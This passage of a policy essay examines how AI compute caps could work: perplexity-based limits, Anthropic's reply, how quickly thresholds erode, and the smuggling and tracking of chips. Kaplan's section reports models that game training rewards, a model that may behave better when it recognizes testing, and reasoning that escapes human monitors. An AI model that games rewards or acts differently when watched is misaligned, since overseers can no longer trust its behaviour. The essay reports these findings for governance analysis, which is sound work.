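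Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to limit what people do with chips after the sale. An operator could connect 128 chips tightly but give the group only a narrow link to the outside, enough for the text of questions and answers but not for the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. This would make it hard to combine many small sites into one big training run. Reinforcement learning has since weakened the idea, because much of its compute goes to generating attempts at problems, which chips can do with little communication between groups.

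### Compute spent on inference

A limit on inference would apply to the use of models after training. A regulator could count chip-hours or the tokens a data centre produces. The operator has both figures, but an outsider would find them hard to check. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring all inference is difficult because a regulator would need to know about every copy of the model. They suggest keeping a model's parameters inside one secure data centre and watching that centre closely.

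The danger depends on what the inference is for. If people fear that large teams of AI agents will speed up AI research beyond human control, it makes sense to limit the amount of inference, because it determines how many agents can work at once. But one answer about how to make a pathogen takes very little compute. A general limit would ration use by students and office workers without preventing that answer.

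*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping compute by purpose. AI companies would regularly disclose how they divided their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. The companies would then reduce the share used to make AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 64 per cent of a company's compute to 19 per cent, while the share serving customers rises from 19 per cent to 51 per cent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

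This cap would leave most of the chips in lawful and profitable use, which should make it easier for companies to accept. The main problem would be relabelling, since a company might log an experiment as safety research or serve customers partly to collect data for the next model. To catch this, an auditor would need to understand the experiments as well as the company's own researchers do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes the company's compute allocation, so at least one developer already sorts its compute by purpose.

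### The price of compute

Capping the price of cloud computing, as Diocletian capped the prices of goods, would make little sense as a safety measure. Cloud companies would rent out less compute, and the firms that own the most chips would use them for their own models. Universities and small companies would struggle to get compute before the cap affected frontier developers.

A tax on compute is more plausible. In the example from the first section, a tax of 40 per unit has the same effect as a cap of 30 units. Buyers pay 70, sellers keep 30, and the treasury collects 1,200. If demand doubles to 200 − P, sales under the tax rise to 80 units and an evader still gains only 40 on each, whereas under the cap sales stay at 30 and the gain from evasion rises to 140 per unit.

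The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the choice between a tax and a limit on quantity in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). When the cost of obeying is uncertain, a limit on quantity is better if harm climbs steeply beyond some point, and a tax is better if harm grows gradually but the cost of cutting back climbs steeply. People who want to cap AI usually fear a point beyond which nobody could regain control, so a quantity cap fits their view better. A tax would suit someone worried about data centres' electricity use.

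Price is also a poor guide to danger. A supplier charges the same for a token of poetry as for a token of malicious code. A developer that trains on its own chips doesn't buy computing time, so a tax would have to apply to the chips or to a measured quantity of computing, and officials would have to do the same counting as under a cap.

### Measured capability

The most direct approach is to limit what a model can do. A developer that learned to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the compute would still be subject to the limit. But the regulator needs a test of capabilities that keeps working as models improve.

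Most tests stop distinguishing between AI models as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 reached 86.4 by 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2 in 2025. No model can legitimately score much above 93 per cent, because about 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors. A limit based on MMLU would now treat models of very different ability as equals. Even while a test still works, its scores rank models without showing how much more dangerous one is than the next.

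Epoch AI addresses the first problem by combining many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which can keep rising as harder tests replace those that have become too easy. But testers can examine a model only after it exists, and by then someone could have stolen it or put it to use. They also have to ensure that the developer has given them the right model and that it is performing as well as it can.

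OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 relies on perplexity, a number that is available earlier and that the company calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Altman, the chief executive, and Brockman, the president, backed it as a shared measure. They suggested limits that could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. Constantin reports that they want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set that limit or who would check it.

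### How perplexity works

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Testers record the probability it gave to the token that actually came. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

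Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens in a text. The product of these probabilities is 1/256. The loss is the natural logarithm of 256, divided by four, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

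Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a huge body of text. If so, progress in prediction is the thing to watch, and perplexity measures it. This one number covers a wide range of abilities and stays useful for longer than an exam. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which might give them warning of abilities that no test has yet revealed. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

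Pachocki also published OpenAI's own record. OpenAI tested 13 models on code from its codebase that it had kept out of training, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change is partly an artefact of the measurement, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this explanation in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

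Mowshowitz also notes that the score had changed little before that. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored almost the same as GPT-4, from nearly three years earlier. If the labs had agreed in 2023 not to improve on GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could have made nearly all of its progress over the next three years without breaking the agreement.

Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose a second developer's model gives the same four-token passage the same overall probability of 1/256 but treats it as two longer tokens. Its perplexity is then the square root of 256, or 16, although it predicted the text equally well. Testers can fix this by dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would also need a common set of texts that no company had trained on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in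 *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could assemble one fairly easily.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the proposal on 4 December and published Anthropic's losses in return, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The table gives some of the figures 机器之心 reports from Anthropic's charts. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Each company measured loss in its own way, so losses are comparable only within a company.

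| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with nearly the same pretraining loss. A rule against losses below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Sonnet models show the same pattern. Across the whole table, though, models with a much lower loss are far more capable, so loss may work better for spotting large jumps in capability than for ranking models of the same period.

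He also argues that developers could make the number worse while giving up almost nothing. They might change how the last stage of training works, train partly on some other objective, or leave the test text in a format the model is not used to. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. By contrast, a company that wanted a poor ECI score would have to sell a worse model or lie. Larsen, Lifland and Westover give an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test makes the perplexity infinite, yet the model could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would notice anything so blatant, but they say it may often be unclear whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

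Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone could make AI less safe, because developers would compensate with more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of environments in which models practise tasks for rewards. If an environment is designed badly, the model can learn to earn rewards without doing the task, and intense training makes this worse. Kaplan reports misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, for four recent Claude models that went through this later training at around the same time. The score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

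Four models from one company are weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognize that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed. OpenAI found a risk in stronger pretraining. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives human monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors get stronger too, but neither company has shown which effect is larger.

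Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still favour a perplexity limit, as long as a reasonable outside body judges compliance. They suspect that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so they would want further limits later. They also worry that a lab under the limit would keep finding better training methods without using them, and that capabilities could jump quickly if the lab broke the agreement or someone stole the methods. Almost any slowdown has some version of this problem. For example, a company that had moved its compute from research to customers could move it back.

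Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, the added measurements would track the danger much better than perplexity does, but they would come later, since a developer can't test how well a finished model evades monitoring until it has trained the model. A developer can watch loss fall during pretraining and stop before the limit.

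## Setting the level and revising it

Lawmakers can set a cap too high or too low. If it is too high, it constrains nobody. In the market from the first section, people trade 50 units when there is no limit, so a cap of 60 changes nothing. America's national cap on sulphur dioxide also had almost no effect by 2012, when an allowance sold for less than a dollar.

If regulators set a cap too far below demand, the reward for evasion grows. A low limit on compute can also be broken by more people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. If 100 H100s are enough to break the limit, the number of data centres large enough to do so rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and small sites are much harder to find. These figures cover data centres of all kinds, so inspectors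 would first have to work out which ones had AI chips.

### Levels in proposals and in law

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify levels. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would forbid training runs above 10^25 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) has a lower limit, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre) have much higher ones. The third column of the table gives the number of H100s that would reach each training limit in 100 days, running at 40 per cent of their full speed on 16-bit numbers. These are common in training, and an H100 processes them at about half the speed of 8-bit numbers.

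| Proposal | Forbidden above | H100s needed | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher, Abecassis and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | 290 | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s in one cluster |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP, or a cluster speed of 10^19 FLOP per second | 290,000 | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP per second |
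| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, or a cluster speed of 10^20 FLOP per second | 290,000 | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second |

The strictest training limit, 10^24 FLOP, is a thousandth of the loosest, 10^27. Under the strictest, a developer could still train Llama 3 8B, which took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, but not much more. Under the loosest, nearly every developer could carry on as before. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 and have been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, growing from 10^26 to 10^27 takes 17 months. Miotti and colleagues' speed limit would bind well before their training limit, because the fastest cluster they allow would need more than three years to reach 10^27.

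The separate limit that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues place on further training closes a loophole. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model on a smaller set of examples, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone with a copy of a powerful model could therefore improve it while staying far below a limit meant for new models.

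The thresholds already in law lie between these extremes. A developer who crosses one takes on extra duties but may still train the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares these thresholds and finds none that imposes a duty on inference.

The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. A developer can contest this with evidence about what the model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if it is just as capable.

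The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97*, this power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

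California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations, and California counts fine-tuning towards it. Under the Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Committee amendments to an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency update the definition on its own from 2027, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

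Neither law settles whether the threshold should rise or fall. California's definition is meant to cover models at the frontier. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, warns that more developers could cross a fixed threshold as computing advances, which is a reason to raise it. But better methods let a smaller training run produce a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower it. A fixed threshold can therefore cover more companies every year while missing more of the dangerous models. A cap meant to prevent a particular ability has to fall as the compute needed for that ability falls, regardless of how much compute frontier models use.

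### How fast an ability slips under the limit

Suppose it takes C FLOP today to train a model with some dangerous ability, the limit is L, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. The ability slips under the limit after t years:

t = ln(C / L) / ln r

If C is 10^26, L is 10^25 and r is 3, t is 2.303 / 1.099, or about 2.1 years. A limit that took effect in December 2026 would stop preventing the ability in January 2029. A limit of 10^24 would last twice as long, which is an argument for starting low.

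The factor of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who looked at pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Scher and Thiergart use it to illustrate the problem: a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects two similar estimates, including a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

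Several newer estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, finds a factor of about 9 among models with the best methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates about 10 for all kinds of training, including reinforcement learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted plans for halting frontier development, forecast 20 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

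*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets only about 2.5. But the main estimate concerns the compute needed to run a model, so the result is a better guide to how fast a cap on inference would loosen.

| Source | Yearly factor (range) | Months until 10^26 slips under 10^25 (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 30 (14–66) |
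| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6 | 15–40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9 (3–40) | 13 (7–25) |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | 12 (7–40) |
| MIRI | 20 (2–200) | 9 (5–40) |

Researchers disagree this much because they have little data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and most tests become too easy for researchers to measure a long trend. The simplest method is to choose a level of ability, pick out each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and draw a line through the points. With only a handful of points, one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points alone would imply that compute needs fall fivefold every month, or by a factor of 5^12 (about 244 million) in a year.

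MIRI used this method on models from 2023 to 2025. The median across levels of ability was 16 a year, and a weighted average gave 60. A commenter on the copy posted to LessWrong objected that a few wasteful models, notably Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drive the result. The commenter argued that their makers had used extra compute to make up for poor methods, so later models were bound to look efficient. This criticism is fair if the question is how fast the best methods improve. But if a regulator sees a new model with a dangerous ability and sets the limit just below the compute it took, the limit will fail quickly if that model was wasteful. The higher figures are therefore more relevant to setting a limit than the criticism suggests.

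Other researchers fit a statistical model to data on AI systems' compute, ability and release dates. Ho's version assumed that every lab's methods were equally good at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Some of the apparent gain also comes from leaving some compute out of the count. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97 per cent of its parent model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, because it learned from the parent's outputs. The 3 per cent doesn't include the compute that trained the parent. A law that counts the compute used to make training data, as the European guidelines do, would therefore loosen somewhat more slowly than these estimates suggest.

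Epoch AI's range seems best for planning because it covers all training and allows for most of these problems, though its author calls the central figure a guess that might change from day to day. If that guess is right, a limit of 10^25 set in December 2026 would stop preventing the ability a year later. The limit could fail as early as July 2027 or last until the spring of 2030.

A cap might slow improvement in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer needed about a sixth as much compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and only 1/26 as much in runs of 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though that is very far beyond the scale of the experiments. If the best ideas help mainly in large runs, developers limited to small ones will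 benefit less from them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of this argument, in which capabilities eventually stagnate once training compute stops growing. The largest past advances also took a lot of compute to develop and test, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

But developers would adapt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that people under a lasting limit might find methods that make ever better use of small runs, as university labs already do to some extent. Ho notes in the Epoch AI article that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

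AI may also speed up the improvement. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, not compute efficiency. But if efficiency also improved twice as fast, a yearly factor of 3 would become 9, and the limit in the example would last less than 13 months instead of 25.

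### Denarii and FLOP

Diocletian's officials also set their price ceilings in denarii, a unit whose meaning changed. In the two decades after the edict, the government kept reducing the metal in a coin that was still officially worth 25 denarii. A merchant held to the old ceilings would have collected as many coins as before, but less metal.

The Roman government, however, made those changes itself and could know how much metal it was taking out of the coins, so it could have raised the price ceilings each time to match. Nobody decides how much ability a FLOP will produce next year, and nobody can measure the change with much confidence even afterwards.

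Each debasement would have made the Roman price ceilings tighter, and merchants would have felt the loss on every sale. A compute limit instead becomes looser as methods improve, and the developers best placed to notice have no reason to complain. The regulator may therefore learn that the limit has failed only when somebody trains the kind of model it was supposed to prevent.

### Ways to keep a limit current

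Lawmakers could write reductions into the law in advance, as governments did for CFCs. That worked for CFCs because a ton of the gas did about as much damage in one year as in the next. With compute, lawmakers would have to guess how fast the amount needed for a given ability will fall. Suppose the limit starts at 10^25 operations and falls threefold a year. If the compute needed actually falls tenfold a year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today drops below the limit after 23 months, compared with 12 months if the limit stayed fixed. If the compute needed only halves each year, then after three years the ability needs 34 times as much compute as the limit allows, up from ten times at the start. The law would then forbid many harmless runs and create new violators for little benefit.

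One advantage of a schedule is that the limit falls unless somebody acts to stop it. Developers could still rush their biggest runs through just before each cut, and their allies in the legislature could vote to postpone the next cut.

An index would replace the guess with a measurement. Each year a public laboratory would train models to the same level of ability, and the limit would fall in proportion to the compute saved. Volunteers already do something similar on a small scale. In the NanoGPT speedrun, described in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, they compete to train a small model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. But a contest this small misses improvements that appear only in large runs, and contestants tailor their methods to the test.

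Developers know far more about large runs than a public laboratory would, and those that wanted a loose limit could keep their best methods out of the index by not publishing them. Depending on which end of Epoch AI's range was used, one year's adjustment would cut a limit of 10^25 to either 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^23, so companies would have a strong reason to challenge the calculation in court.

A technical body with power to amend the limit could use the same evidence without being tied to a formula. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, and cite the European Commission's power to do so as an example. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also recommends regularly updating the counting rules, since a developer can escape a lower limit if the rules don't cover a new way of training.

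The European figure has not changed, which shows that a power to revise a limit may go unused. The European Parliament and the Council can each veto an amendment, and companies would press for a higher number, much as American steel firms pressed for higher price ceilings in 1946. A body with full discretion could also favour one company by setting the limit just above its next training run and just below its rival's. Lawmakers could reduce these risks by letting the body lower the limit on its own while reserving increases for themselves.

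An expiry date would force everyone to review the limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop making their best AI more capable while their stocks of chips keep growing. If one secretly starts again, the other needs time to discover this and respond. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause. Because compute doubles every six months, after two years it would need only 5.7 months.

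As that time shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. After 18.9 months, it falls below 6.9 months, and monitoring then costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not work at all. Gan assumed most of these inputs, so the exact durations mean little, but any pause that lets chips pile up will have some version of this problem. A first review after five years could easily come too late.

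If a cap has an expiry date, its opponents can wait for it to lapse. A single government could block the renewal of a treaty, and a deadlocked legislature could let a cap expire, as happened with American price control in 1946. Under the European rule, by contrast, the Commission's power continues unless somebody objects. A cap could similarly have a fixed review date but stay in force until lawmakers replaced it.

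A limit on compute cannot be lowered forever to keep up with better training methods. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that such limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He therefore wants to slow the improvement in methods by restricting research that raises general capabilities or makes it easier to train one model across many scattered sites. He thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need a restriction of this kind. In the example, slowing the improvement from a factor of 10 a year to a factor of 2 would extend the life of the limit from 12 months to 40.

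To enforce this, officials could keep track of researchers and interview them regularly. Barnett thinks the people who can advance the frontier are still few enough that a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret programme without being noticed. But researchers can move to countries that don't cooperate, and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military laboratories. If AI systems can do the research themselves, monitoring researchers will achieve much less.

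Limits on research are the easiest of these remedies for a government to abuse. A method that trains a harmless model with less compute can often do the same for a dangerous one, so officials could justify suppressing a good deal of ordinary computer science. Large companies might welcome a ban that held back rivals with less compute. A ban only on publication would be worse, because companies would keep improving their methods in private while the regulator lost the evidence it needed to revise the limit.

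## Tracking AI chips and finding hidden ones

A limit on compute, at any level, works only if officials know where the chips are. American export controls are the best test so far of whether they can track them. The controls cover a product that very few companies make, and the government has been revising them since 2022, but China still has a large black market in the chips.

### The black market

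Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI compute. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, so the upper end of the range is much less certain than the lower.

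The median estimate of smuggled compute is equal to a third of China's AI compute, which is a large share because the controls exist to limit that compute. It is only about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, which totals about 20 million H100-equivalents, and Nvidia calls the trade "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

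Cruder evidence also points to a large trade. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. The sellers' claimed stocks implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though sellers can exaggerate or advertise the same goods twice.

Customs records are harder to inflate. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A gap of more than $3 billion is difficult to explain by the innocent causes of mismatched trade figures, such as goods passing through a third port. Governments used the same kind of comparison against CFC smugglers after 1997.

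*Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports asking prices of up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the American price. That implies an American price of roughly $600,000, so a smuggler could gain up to $2.8 million on each server before paying for transport, bribes or concealment. The high price suggests that the controls do make the chips hard to get, because if smuggling were easy, sellers would undercut one another until most of this gap disappeared.

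Stricter enforcement can raise the reward further, as a tighter cap did in the first section's example. In June 2026, the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*).

Closing one route can also move the chips to another. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese firms. Data centres that could no longer rent them out may have sold them instead. One Shenzhen dealer said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

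### What the prosecutions show

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that American prosecutors have charged 14 people in five cases. Many of the details remain allegations. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a common pattern in which a front company buys the chips lawfully from an American supplier, the paperwork names a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends them on to China.

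In a Florida case, the front company was an estate agency that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal. In a Los Angeles case, the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries needed no licence at the time. Prosecutors in Houston allege that Nvidia's markings were replaced at a warehouse with those of a nonexistent brand. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California company owner over servers worth more than $300 million.

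The largest case involves people who worked for or with the server maker Super Micro. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports charges against three people in March 2026 over at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. This is more than twice Faisal's total for four federal cases, so the two figures evidently measure different things.

In August 2025 Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. They also say a recording from December 2025 shows a Taiwanese broker and others swapping serial-number labels just before a Commerce Department inspection. The broker pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and agreed to testify if asked. A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty, the third defendant is at large, and the company faces no charges.

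In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan also charged nine people over 130 B300 servers, 74 of which they say reached China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure, and that this was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

The evidence in these cases includes business records, a recording and now a participant's testimony. If the prosecutors are right, counting the machines achieved little because nobody confirmed that each one worked and was the one the factory had shipped. An inspector could check a random sample by switching the machines on and reading each chip's identity electronically, because a printed label doesn't prove which chips are inside.

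A front company with no history may fool a careless supplier, but an experienced insider knows what the supplier checks. Galbraith thought administrators made large firms easier to control, but some of them can also help a smuggler if they stand to gain.

### American rules at the end of 2026

Under the January rule on sales to China, an exporter seeking a case-by-case licence must have an independent American laboratory test chips from each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory choose the sample. The exporter must also list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and the buyer must screen its customers. The tests can confirm what leaves the United States, but they can't show where the chips are a year later.

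At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott named smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as ways around the controls. He complained that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The rule that took effect on 19 November already targeted intermediaries and remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Data centres that already supply significant compute to Chinese firms have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

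The November rule also adds together the compute of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work and data as a single system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit on remote access just by splitting a large group of chips between two buildings. But an exporter needs this licence only if it knows how the data centre will use the chips, so a buyer who deceives the exporter can still get around the rule.

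No American law yet requires chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported chips had gone to a forbidden country. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and electronic location signals among the options. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

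By early December lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and it allows "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about notice is strong, because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly prepared for an inspection that they knew was coming.

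### Following new chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that anyone with enough chips to break an agreement must be monitored. Governments then have to monitor every new chip, make sure that monitored sites obey the rules, and find existing undeclared chips. The eight proposals they compare focus mostly on monitored sites.

The table summarizes the main tools, drawing on their assessment and on that of Scher and Thiergart.

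| Tool | What it can establish | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production tracking | How many chips exist and who received them | Few factories to monitor, but no complete system yet | Chips can disappear after delivery |
| Inspections and cameras | Whether declared chips are still in place | Usable now | Host must let inspectors in |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Feasibility disputed | Needs a secret key that nobody can extract |
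| Power and network measurement | How busy chips are and, less reliably, what they are doing | Partly developed | Operators can disguise the work |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether a log is true | Needs a site that all sides trust | Does not reveal undeclared chips |
| Tamper-resistant processors | What a chip is computing | Still in development | May not withstand a determined government |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Usable now | Miss small sites |

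New chips are the easiest to track because their supply chain depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging process that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

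With so few suppliers, inspectors could compare the records of one against those of another. Suppose an AI chip needs five stacks of memory. If memory makers delivered five million stacks for it and the packaging plant reported 900,000 chips, inspectors would ask what happened to the other 500,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 chips. Some would be defective or still in storage, and the plant could show those to the inspectors.

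Koopmanschap and Barten would track each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. They would also halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They think a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex for anyone to build in secret today. But their analysis leaves politics aside. China makes its own AI chips, and a government that refused inspections would be unlikely to agree to shut its factories.

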